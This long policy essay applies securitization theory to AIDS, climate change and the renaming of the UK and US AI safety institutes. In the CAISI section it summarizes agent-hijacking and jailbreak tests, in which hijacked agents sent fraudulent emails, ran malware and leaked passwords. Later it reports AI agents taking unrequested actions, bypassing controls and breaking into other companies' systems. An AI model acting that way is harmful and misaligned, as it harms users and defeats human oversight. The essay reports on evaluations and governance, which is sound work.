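In *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics*, Selgelid and Enemark consider setting a high threshold for calling a disease a security issue and limiting the label to germs that spread rapidly, because securitization may suspend ordinary rights. This rule would include a new and lethal influenza but exclude HIV, which spreads slowly and has killed tens of millions of people. The speed of spread is a sensible way to judge whether there is time for debate, but it doesn't reliably show how much a danger matters.

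### Did the word bring the money?

Resolution 1308 had become the standard evidence that HIV was securitized, but Colin McInnes and Simon Rushton, two British scholars of global health, later argued that only some governments and officials had accepted the security claim. Much of the UN went on treating AIDS as a matter of health, development and human rights. The predictions of failing armies and states had also rested on thin data, and the link between the disease and instability turned out to be much less direct than the speakers of 2000 had suggested.

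The rise in spending has other plausible causes. In 2001 an Indian manufacturer, Cipla, offered a combination of AIDS drugs for about $350 per patient a year, when the same treatment had cost more than $10,000 in rich countries. This made it realistic to budget for treating millions of poor people. Activists had been demanding this for years, and American evangelicals had taken up the cause. Bush called his programme "a work of mercy" when he announced it, in a speech that also devoted a long passage to the threat from Iraq. He was plainly willing to use the language of security in that speech, but he chose different language for AIDS. The security argument may still have helped by bringing the disease to the attention of presidents and finance ministers, but nobody can separate its contribution from the rest with any confidence.

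The capture that Elbe feared was also limited. Congress placed PEPFAR under a coordinator at the State Department, and most of the money passed through civilian aid and health agencies. The outside priorities that did shape the programme came from religious conservatives. For several years the law required a third of prevention funds to go to promoting abstinence until marriage. Elbe's worry about soldiers has more support, since Resolution 1308 dealt mostly with people in uniform.

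HIV looks closest to what Floyd, in E-International Relations' *Interview*, calls a "rhetorical securitization", in which an audience at least tacitly accepts a claim about a threat. A "full" securitization also requires a relevant change in behaviour. Spending on AIDS changed enormously, but the threat was probably not the reason. Some of what followed looks more like riskification. *Risking lives* (Elbe, 2008) similarly compares parts of the security response to AIDS with insurance, which governments use to manage the welfare of whole populations.

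### Deudney's case against borrowing the language of war

Ten years before the Council's debate on AIDS, the American political scientist Daniel Deudney warned environmentalists against the same strategy. His 1990 article "The Case Against Linking Environmental Degradation and National Security" made three arguments.

Deudney's first argument is that the two problems have little in common. National security is mainly about organized violence between states, whereas pollution, as Wæver also observed, is mostly unintended. Armies deal with violence through secrecy, hierarchy and expensive equipment, while cleaner air depends on openness and on changes in the habits of millions of people. Second, environmentalists hoped to borrow the energy with which nations go to war, but that energy comes from nationalism, which divides "us" from "them", and pollution that crosses borders requires cooperation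 with "them". Finally, Deudney thought that environmental decline was unlikely to cause many wars between states, so its link to national security was weak even in the traditional sense.

Someone who accepts all three arguments can still reply that security was never only about war. E-International Relations' *Climate Change, Environmental Security Studies and the Morality of Climate Security* treats large-scale climate change as an objective existential threat, one that endangers survival whether or not anyone has noticed. Rising seas can destroy a low-lying island state as completely as an enemy can. The reply succeeds against Deudney's first argument if "security" means survival. It is weaker against his second, because the islanders need other countries to burn less coal, and a sense of national peril does not by itself make those countries more willing to do so.

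Researchers disagree about whether casting climate change as a security threat has changed policy. Oels, in a chapter on climate security, reports that most existing research had found a negligible effect on policy, but she also cites studies that found a shift in international climate policy. *What's at Stake in Securitising Climate Change?* (2013) warns that the security framing could instead help justify larger military budgets without addressing the causes of climate change.

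### From a virus to AI

Several of these arguments apply to AI almost unchanged. Like the AIDS campaigners, people who work on AI safety mostly began outside the security services and want governments to pay attention. A researcher who warns officials about a foreign rival's models while privately worrying about losing control of everyone's models would fail Floyd's sincerity condition. Deudney's mismatch between problem and remedy applies most strongly to loss of control, which can happen without hostile intent and which one country may not be able to prevent alone. It applies much less to a criminal who uses a model to break into a bank. Routinely testing models before release and fixing the weaknesses found is closer to Corry's riskification than to an emergency measure.

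The comparison with AIDS fails at an important point because HIV is not a military asset. Governments have made weapons out of other germs, but no army wanted more HIV, and a general who took charge of the response would still have wanted the virus gone. An AI model that can find flaws in an enemy's software is useful to the agency that tests it. That agency may prefer to keep the ability, or keep quiet about it, when a health official in the same position would want it removed. The fairly reassuring record on AIDS therefore offers little guidance about the form of capture that matters most for AI.

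The evidence of danger also differs. By 2000 doctors had counted the deaths, and the dispute was about how they would affect states. Misuse of AI already has victims, but the claim that AI systems could escape human control and threaten humanity's survival rests largely on forecasts and on tests in artificial settings. Floyd's first condition is that the threat be real and sufficiently probable. Experts disagree widely about how probable loss of control is, so for now it would be hard to show that emergency powers based on it meet her condition. Precautions of the kind Corry describes are easier to justify, since a government can reasonably pay for inspectors and reserves against a disaster that may never come.

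## Did renaming the UK institute securitize AI safety?

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Governments had met in Paris for an AI summit only days before, but Kyle announced the change in Munich, to an audience whose work is war and diplomacy.

### What Kyle announced

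According to that day's UK government press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, and study ways to stop people using AI to make images of child abuse. The institute would also assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

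Some of these partnerships were probably older than the announcement suggested. The press release described the work with the defence laboratory in the future tense. But ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology, that the institute's scientists "collaborate closely" with the laboratory and would continue to work with partners across government.

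The wording about what the institute would leave out also varied. According to the press release, it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle repeated this to Onwurah and added that his department was dealing with bias in other ways, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on remedies for discrimination by AI systems. He used softer wording in *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), a written statement to Parliament on the same day as the letter. He wrote that the team's work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias, and that its priorities had always been the ones the new name described. The statement therefore reads like a description of existing practice rather than a decision about future work, as the press release does, though neither forbids the institute to study bias.

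The press release doesn't mention loss of control. That may be why the *Fortune* article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported that the institute no longer seemed focused on the possibility of AI "running amok". But Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the institute's scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control". In both documents of 24 February, he also cited an international review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users.

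Kyle promised in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, its chair, said the focus had been on security from the start.

### The five questions applied

Kyle was a cabinet minister, but he was responsible for technology and growth, not defence or policing. He told the conference that AI posed risks to the British people, their way of life and "the sovereignty and stability which underpins it". He blamed state-sponsored hackers, fraudsters and people who use AI to help them plan violence. An analyst following Wæver would look for the word "sovereignty", because Wæver's account of security starts from a state's ability to govern itself.

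He did not claim that Britain's survival was at risk. His most detailed example was a fraud in which criminals imitated bank officials on a video call and stole $25 million, a serious crime but not a threat to the state. Early in the speech he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", and he argued that growth depends on controlling risk because businesses will only use AI they trust. A speaker following the Copenhagen School's "grammar of security" would have put survival far ahead of growth.

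Kyle also didn't need anyone's acceptance, because he was renaming an office inside his own department. He informed Parliament ten days afterwards, and Onwurah's committee could question the decision but not reverse it. The AI companies could have refused to cooperate, since the institute has no legal right to see their models. But they had agreed to cooperate under the old name, so their continued cooperation doesn't show that they accepted a new claim about national security.

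No rule changed either. The institute gained no authority to enter a laboratory, demand a model or delay a release. Its routines changed somewhat more, because the criminal misuse team was new and Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether "open or closed". (Anyone can download the weights of an open model, while the developer of a closed one keeps them private.)

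Under the 1998 book's definition, the renaming was at most a weak securitizing move. Kyle spoke of sovereignty but did not claim that survival was at stake or that he could set rules aside. Wæver's earlier essay, which makes securitization depend on what elites say, comes closer to supporting the label, but it also requires the speaker to claim a special right to act, and Kyle claimed none. The renaming clearly fails Salter's test, which requires new executive powers.

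The renaming passes Floyd's test, though narrowly. Kyle identified a threat, set up a team and cited the threat to justify it. On that reading, he securitized the criminal use of AI, which is a small part of AI safety, and the police were already dealing with fraud and child abuse. A researcher in the Paris tradition would be more interested in when staff from the defence laboratory and the NCSC began working with the institute. If they began before February 2025, as Kyle's letter suggests, the new name reflected an earlier change in who did the work.

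Corry's concept of riskification seems to describe the renaming best. The institute tests models so that policymakers have evidence and developers can fix weaknesses, and Kyle kept this method when he changed the institute's name. He stressed that the staff were scientists, not politicians.

### A name chosen for Washington?

Applying Balzacq's version of the theory means looking more closely at the audience. Meyer thought the new mission was part of a British strategy of "falling into lockstep" with President Trump, who had cancelled his predecessor's executive order on AI a few weeks earlier. At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the final declaration. The press release on the institute fits this pattern. Its title promised growth, and it announced an agreement with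 the American company Anthropic to explore how its model, Claude, could help public services.

Kyle's remark about free speech also supports Meyer's view. When Rishi Sunak's government launched the institute in November 2023, it listed bias and misinformation among the subjects to study, but policing speech was never part of the institute's job. Kyle had little reason to deny that the institute policed speech unless he thought some listeners suspected it did. In his own speech in Munich the same day, Vance accused European governments, including Britain's, of retreating from free speech.

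This evidence is all circumstantial. The British government said it did not sign in Paris because of concerns about global governance and national security. Security had been part of the institute's purpose from the beginning. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute's origins to a 2023 meeting at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak that AI's progress had profound implications for government, jobs and national security.

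A government can want both tests for weapons risks and good relations with Washington. The wish to please the new administration and promote growth explains the timing, the free-speech remark and perhaps the choice of the word "security". It doesn't explain the criminal misuse team very well, or why Kyle kept talking about loss of control to an audience that included the Americans. To the extent that Meyer is right, Kyle used "security" to make the institute's work sound less alarming to people tired of hearing about "safety", which is almost the opposite of what the Copenhagen School would expect. He also didn't ask them for emergency powers.

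### Did the institute's work change?

Kyle's promise can be compared with the institute's original remit. In November 2023, the UK government announced in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the institute would explore "all the risks", from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the extreme case of humanity losing control of AI completely.

By that standard, the promise was wrong about bias. The institute had run tests such as the one on career advice to teenagers, and Meyer notes that it had invited grant applications on problems such as biased AI in transport and emergency services. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told him that the government risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". Kyle's list of other programmes only partly answers this complaint, because supporting remedies for discrimination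 is different from testing the most capable models for it before release.

The institute stopped researching bias after the renaming, but it kept researching manipulation, another social harm. It has a line of research on "human influence" and published a large study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people. In June 2026 it released a set of tests, in five languages, based on how users try to find out whether they are talking to an AI.

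The work on cyber-attacks continued and became much more prominent. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* was the first public overview of two years of testing, which the institute described as covering "national security and public safety". Its researchers also measured the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete on their own. They first found that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 they estimated the doubling time at under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

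Ministers began to use such findings to warn the public. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders dated 15 April, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote that new models could do hacking work that had previously required rare expertise. Liz Kendall had succeeded Kyle as technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis was the security minister. According to the law firm Wiggin's *Government publishes open letter to businesses*, they relied on the institute's tests of Mythos, an Anthropic model then available only to selected users. The institute had found it "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model.

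The AI Security Institute also carried out Kyle's instruction to test open models. It reported on its website that two leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both from Chinese developers, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap matters for policy because a developer can withdraw a closed model or restrict its users, but cannot recall an open model people have already downloaded.

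The institute also continued to work on loss of control. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund, initially worth about £15 million, for research into making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. In May 2026 it published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee and how current oversight methods could fail as capabilities improve.

The institute withholds some of its results, so its publications can't show how staff divide their time between misuse by attackers and loss of control over AI. They do show that Meyer's worry about loss of control was premature. Kyle's promise held up well for misuse and loss of control but badly for discrimination.

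### An inspectorate without powers

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, a seat at the cabinet table. In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the present with the Industrial Revolution. He said that the laws Parliament had passed to protect children in the mills achieved little until the government created a factory inspectorate in 1833, at first with only four inspectors. He praised the institute's "over a hundred" technical experts and promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

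The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which accompanied the speech, used a more military vocabulary. Narayan wanted Britain to be among "the hardest countries in the world to attack using artificial intelligence". But it also discussed loss of control, which can happen without an attacker. The government would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight. It would also consider how to report near misses as well as actual incidents. The institute and the NCSC were also working out how to respond to an accident or attack involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments normally plan for.

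Narayan's historical comparison is awkward for the institute because the inspectors of 1833 had a legal right to enter the mills and could make binding rules. The institute has neither power and was not asking for them. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on the day of the speech, says the institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It hoped to work with the companies to develop good practice that might later become formal technical standards.

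Others wanted the government to go further. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) criticized the government for not introducing a bill after more than a year. It proposed a law against developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at most cognitive tasks, with the institute as the likely regulator. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* made a less sweeping case. It argued that the promise had relied heavily on hypothetical abilities in 2024, but that models such as Mythos had since made the danger real.

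The weakness of voluntary access became public in September 2026. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* describes a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The leader of the Liberal Democrats raised the report in the House of Commons. A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier. Both statements can be true, because under voluntary access each company decides whether and when the institute sees its models.

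By October, an article for PoliticsHome, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026), described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. A developer that shows the institute a flaw today risks little more than embarrassment, but it might share less if the institute had the legal power to ban its product. One solution would be to give legal powers to a separate regulator and let the institute advise it. Keeping access voluntary also has a drawback, because such access is least dependable when a company or a foreign government has something to gain by refusing it.

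Ministers could propose a bill on frontier AI without calling AI an emergency. They would have to explain the bill to Parliament, which could amend or reject it, and companies could challenge the regulator's decisions in court. The Copenhagen School would call this politicization, and the bill would constrain AI developers far more than the new name did. The measures Burnham announced on 30 November did not include such a bill.

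The institute's place in government has become less clear. In October its website still called it a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But the government published Narayan's speech under the names of the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and the Cabinet Office answered for the institute in September. In May 2026, according to The Star, the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also AI adviser to Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor as prime minister. The institute seems to be moving towards the centre of government, and these documents do not place it under the Ministry of Defence or an intelligence agency.

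### The letter of 29 November 2026

The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026, and the government published their four-page letter the next day at his request. The letter was mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable successor, which builds another, without human involvement. The directors said this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

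According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the evidence came from three years of the institute's own research and from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent groups. In August 2026 Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher was overseeing AI agents that did nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Neither figure means that an AI system built its successor alone, and Anthropic had not recorded a fully autonomous development process.

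The directors' argument doesn't depend on full autonomy. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand some of the checking to other AI systems. Any error those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Outsiders might learn of the problem late, because companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some.

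The letter also acknowledged that much of its data came from the developers' own assessments. It noted that progress could be slowed by shortages of computing power or training data, or by the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. The directors promised draft standards on monitoring models, managing risk and keeping automated research open to scrutiny, but these would be voluntary.

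Burnham's response was more urgent. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) quotes him as saying that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" and that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He told MPs that he didn't want to be alarmist, but his language comes much closer to the grammar of security than Kyle's speech did, because he described a danger to people everywhere, said that time was short, and put the issue at the top of Britain's agenda for the G20, the group of large economies it would chair in 2027. In the press release, his office called the subject "AI safety", the term Kyle had removed from the institute's name.

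Circumstances helped him to be heard, as Balzacq would expect, because the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had happened only the week before. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* cites the journalist Tom Ough's view that it took both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI, but no one can say which mattered more. The attack was a case of misuse, while the letter was mainly about loss of control.

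The measures Burnham announced broke no rules. He would chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and he asked the Cabinet Secretary, who heads the civil service, to commission a review of every department's cyber defences. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. His office's description of the bill that day covered cyber-attacks and did not mention the changes on loss of control that the government had said it would explore in October. To address loss of control, he relied on the institute's voluntary standards and on a "Manchester Compact" that he hoped the G20 would agree. The compact would rest on human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI out of the hands of "bad actors".

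Unlike Kyle in 2025, Burnham needed the consent of people who could refuse. The United States belongs to the G20, and the Associated Press points out that Trump had already dismissed the need for international guardrails. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

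## Did replacing the US institute securitize AI safety?

Less than four months after Kyle's speech in Munich, the American government also removed "safety" from its institute's name, but it did not replace it with "security". The *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June. In it, Lutnick treated foreign AI as a threat to national security, but he also accused earlier officials of using national security as a pretext.

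Five days before the announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the administration planned to keep "safety" in the name, and that an early draft of the press release gave the body largely the duties it already had. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Lutnick telling an awards ceremony on 27 May that people want somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?" He added that "we're not going to regulate it". A week later, his announcement used "safety" only in the institute's old name. The name apparently changed late, after officials had drafted most of the duties.

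### What Lutnick announced

Several of the center's six tasks assumed a hostile foreign power. Its staff were to compare American systems with those of "adversaries", track the spread of foreign AI and the state of international competition, and look for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and "other covert, malicious behavior". They were also to develop tests with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies.

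Lutnick also told them to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" leave room for other subjects, but "demonstrable" sets a standard of proof. Testers can show that a model writes working malicious code, but they can't show in the same way that some future model will escape human control. Lutnick's choice of examples also left out bias, which the standard doesn't explain, because the UK institute had demonstrated bias quite easily with its test on career advice.

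He then wrote that officials had imposed "censorship and regulations" on the industry "under the guise of national security", and that these standards would no longer limit innovators, but he gave no example. The institute had worked through voluntary agreements and had no power to regulate or censor anyone. He may have meant President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Trump had since cancelled. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. It fits the complaint about regulation fairly well, but nothing in the institute's work obviously matches the complaint about censorship.

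Wæver had made a similar accusation against the communist governments of Eastern Europe. Cabinet secretaries rarely make this argument, and it is more unusual that Lutnick promised immediately afterwards that AI will remain "secure to our national security standards". He objected to using national security to justify restricting American companies, but not to using it to justify inspecting Chinese ones.

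### The security agencies were already there

The institute had brought in the security agencies while it still had "safety" in its name. On 20 November 2024, in the last months of the Biden administration, it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members, which included the Defense Department's office for digital technology and AI, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, and the Department of Homeland Security with its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The National Institutes of Health was the main civilian science agency among them.

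The members agreed to work together on new tests, risk assessments and red-teaming. Their subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, critical infrastructure and "conventional military capabilities", a longer list than the three examples Lutnick gave the following year. Gina Raimondo, his predecessor, called trustworthy AI "a public safety and national security imperative". She was about to host the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco, and evidently saw no conflict between that network and the members' work.

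In 2024, the taskforce was already supposed to stop adversaries from "misusing American innovation", which framed American models as the source of the danger and gave the government a reason to test them. Lutnick kept those tests and added a concern that Americans might use an adversary's models.

The taskforce has grown under the new name. In a note dated May 2026, NIST put its membership at more than ten agencies. The original announcement named six bodies, but it counted the NSA separately from the Defense Department, so the two figures may not be comparable. NIST did not name the new members, so it is unclear from the note whether they came from the intelligence services or from civilian departments.

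For a researcher in the Paris tradition, the security turn in American testing therefore began by November 2024 at the latest. She would also notice that a civilian measurement institute led the project, and that the security agencies joined it without taking over the institute.

### Securitization, desecuritization or promotion?

Observers disagreed about how much the June 2025 announcement changed. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece published by the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a pivot away from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, took the opposite view. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". MacKenzie was right that work continued on tests for weapons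 and hacking, but Carvao described the new official purpose more accurately.

The case for calling the announcement securitization is weak. Lutnick did not say that the country's survival was at stake, and he claimed no special powers. The agencies that a Paris School analyst would look for were already involved before the announcement.

Desecuritization partly describes the institute's replacement. Lutnick rejected security as a reason to regulate American developers, and the government, which had treated their models as a danger in 2023, now treated them mainly as an asset. But desecuritization also means returning an issue to ordinary politics, where Congress might discuss what rules the companies should follow. Lutnick promised the companies that there would be no rules, and he left the security agencies in place.

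Most of the text is about helping industry. CAISI would be companies' "primary point of contact" in the government, enhance American innovation, resist "burdensome" foreign regulation and work for American "dominance" of international standards. Warnings about Chinese models also fit this motive, because they do American companies no harm and may bring them customers. The motive explains less well why Lutnick kept testing American models for weapons risks, although companies have their own reasons to want such tests. On balance, he was promoting American developers and applying the language of security mostly to their foreign competitors.

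### When the threat is a rival's product

CAISI published its first large study of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan had instructed it to evaluate them that July. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes the results. CAISI tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 sets of questions and tasks. Some of the sets were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

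The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model did. The differences in security were much larger. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent abandon its user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and passed on users' passwords. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

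CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. iHLS, a security news site, describes the test as 190 questions on Chinese history and politics. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a later evaluation of another Chinese model, gives a better sense of scale than this ratio. The model matched about 26% of party talking points when asked in Chinese, 7% in English, and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic. An American asking in English would see far less of the slant than someone in China asking in Chinese.

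Lutnick called the DeepSeek study a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The results don't support so broad a claim, because CAISI had tested models from only one foreign country and had learned nothing about French or Canadian ones. Weak protection against hijacking is a good reason for a company to avoid a product, whoever made it. One of the headline findings, that an American model did similar work for 35% less on average, had little to do with security. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5 mini.

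The next DeepSeek study, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, appeared on 1 May 2026 and reads quite differently. It covers only ability and cost, and CAISI wrote it without the word "adversary". The staff used nine benchmarks in five subjects and combined the scores with a method from educational testing called item response theory. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

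p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance. CAISI looked for the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results, giving each subject equal weight, and converted the abilities into points. A lead of 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so the American model's odds were more than ten times as high.

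CAISI concluded that the Chinese model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the leading American ones. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44% and 78%. The private test is probably the better guide because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, but outsiders can't check it. CAISI stated that it had committed to its set of tests in advance instead of picking them by their results.

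CAISI also published a finding unfavourable to American companies. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, by as much as 53%, although it cost up to 41% more on the other two. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks had worked on that Chinese model, though it answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did. The assessment rated the model's hacking skills as similar to those of an American model released four months earlier, which agrees with the UK institute's estimate for the leading Chinese open models.

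The measurements seem sound, then, and a civilian scientist could have made them whatever the institute was called. The security framing affected which country's models CAISI examined for political slant and what Lutnick said about the results. He described a threat to American leadership of a market. He had some reason for concern, since downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. But losing customers to a free Chinese product is a trade problem, and it becomes a security problem only if the product is also a way to spy, sabotage or deceive. CAISI's results on hijacking show that criminals could exploit the models, but not that the Chinese government had planted the weakness.

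### A name with neither word

In autumn 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump signed the executive order published by the White House as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) on 29 September. The order's text, as given in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but does not require them to change old regulations or contracts.

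The order renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence", but for now the new term covers exactly the technologies that federal law already defined as artificial intelligence, including spam filters. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition. Most people who study AI use "super intelligence" much more narrowly. Hammond used it in something like their sense in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, when his think tank renamed its own AI programme in November. He called such systems "an urgent question of national readiness".

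Trump's reasons had more to do with the word "artificial" than with readiness. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes him as saying, "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial. It's very powerful." A week earlier, he had told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The *Hindustan Times* suggested that he wanted to improve AI's reputation, and cited a poll in which 71% of Americans favoured stricter guardrails and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. If so, "super intelligence" was a curious choice, because campaigners who want to ban superintelligence had spent years using the word as a warning.

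By 30 September, NIST had already retitled its web page on AI, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*. Its description of the renamed center repeats Lutnick's six tasks from 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI", and still includes "demonstrable risks" and "adversaries".

Work that began at the AI Safety Institute also continued through both renamings. FedScoop reports that Scale AI's partnership with the center dates to February 2025, when the center still had its original name. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. The partnership produced DualChem, a set of 600 questions that Scale published after the second renaming.

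In October the center expanded its work on AI safety, although its name no longer mentioned safety. It worked with two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, to write guidance on loss of control. The guidance gives ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents take unrequested actions and bypass their controls. According to ExecutiveGov, these include shutting down the behaviour, confirming that the agents are contained before they resume work, and notifying the government. OpenAI and Anthropic had by then reported that their agents had broken into other companies' systems, so there was already evidence of the risk.

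A name without "safety" or "security" therefore considerably weakens the argument from names. Anyone who judged the center by its name would have expected its safety work to shrink in June 2025 and the security agencies to lose interest, but the October guidance and the growth of TRAINS don't fit that prediction. The names are better evidence of whom politicians wanted to please. Lutnick was addressing companies that disliked regulation, and Trump was addressing a public that had grown suspicious of AI. Names could still matter if they affect who applies for jobs at the center or what Congress expects of it, but such effects would be slow and hard to measure.

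### The five questions applied again

In Washington, Lutnick ran an economic department and, like Kyle, did not speak for the armed forces or the intelligence services.

Kyle and Lutnick described different dangers. Kyle spoke of Britain's sovereignty and stability, and saw the threat as coming mostly from fraudsters and hackers. Lutnick spoke of dominance, which he saw as threatened by rival states and, to some extent, regulators. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, an official website, continues in Lutnick's style and presents the technology as a race with "economic and security rewards" for the winner. Losing a race is usually survivable, and neither man described the existential threat that the Copenhagen School requires.

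Lutnick, like Kyle, could rename an office in his own department without anyone's approval. But he needed companies to keep signing voluntary agreements, and he offered them a friendlier government in return. Neither man broke a rule or gained a power, so both renamings fail Salter's test. Lutnick moved further from securitization than Kyle did, because he presented the absence of rules as the purpose of the change. Even the later Executive Order 14409, the White House's *PROMOTING ADVANCED ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE INNOVATION AND SECURITY* (2026), opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation".

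Routines changed more in the United States than in Britain. Britain added a team on criminal misuse and stopped its research on bias. The United States made its evaluations of Chinese models a regular series and extended a taskforce of security agencies. The series passes Floyd's test more clearly than anything in the British case, because the administration named a threat, CAISI changed what it did, and Lutnick cited the threat to justify the change. He securitized Chinese AI, on her definition. Voluntary agreements still covered the safety of American models, and CAISI's work on those models looks like riskification, as does most of the British institute's work.

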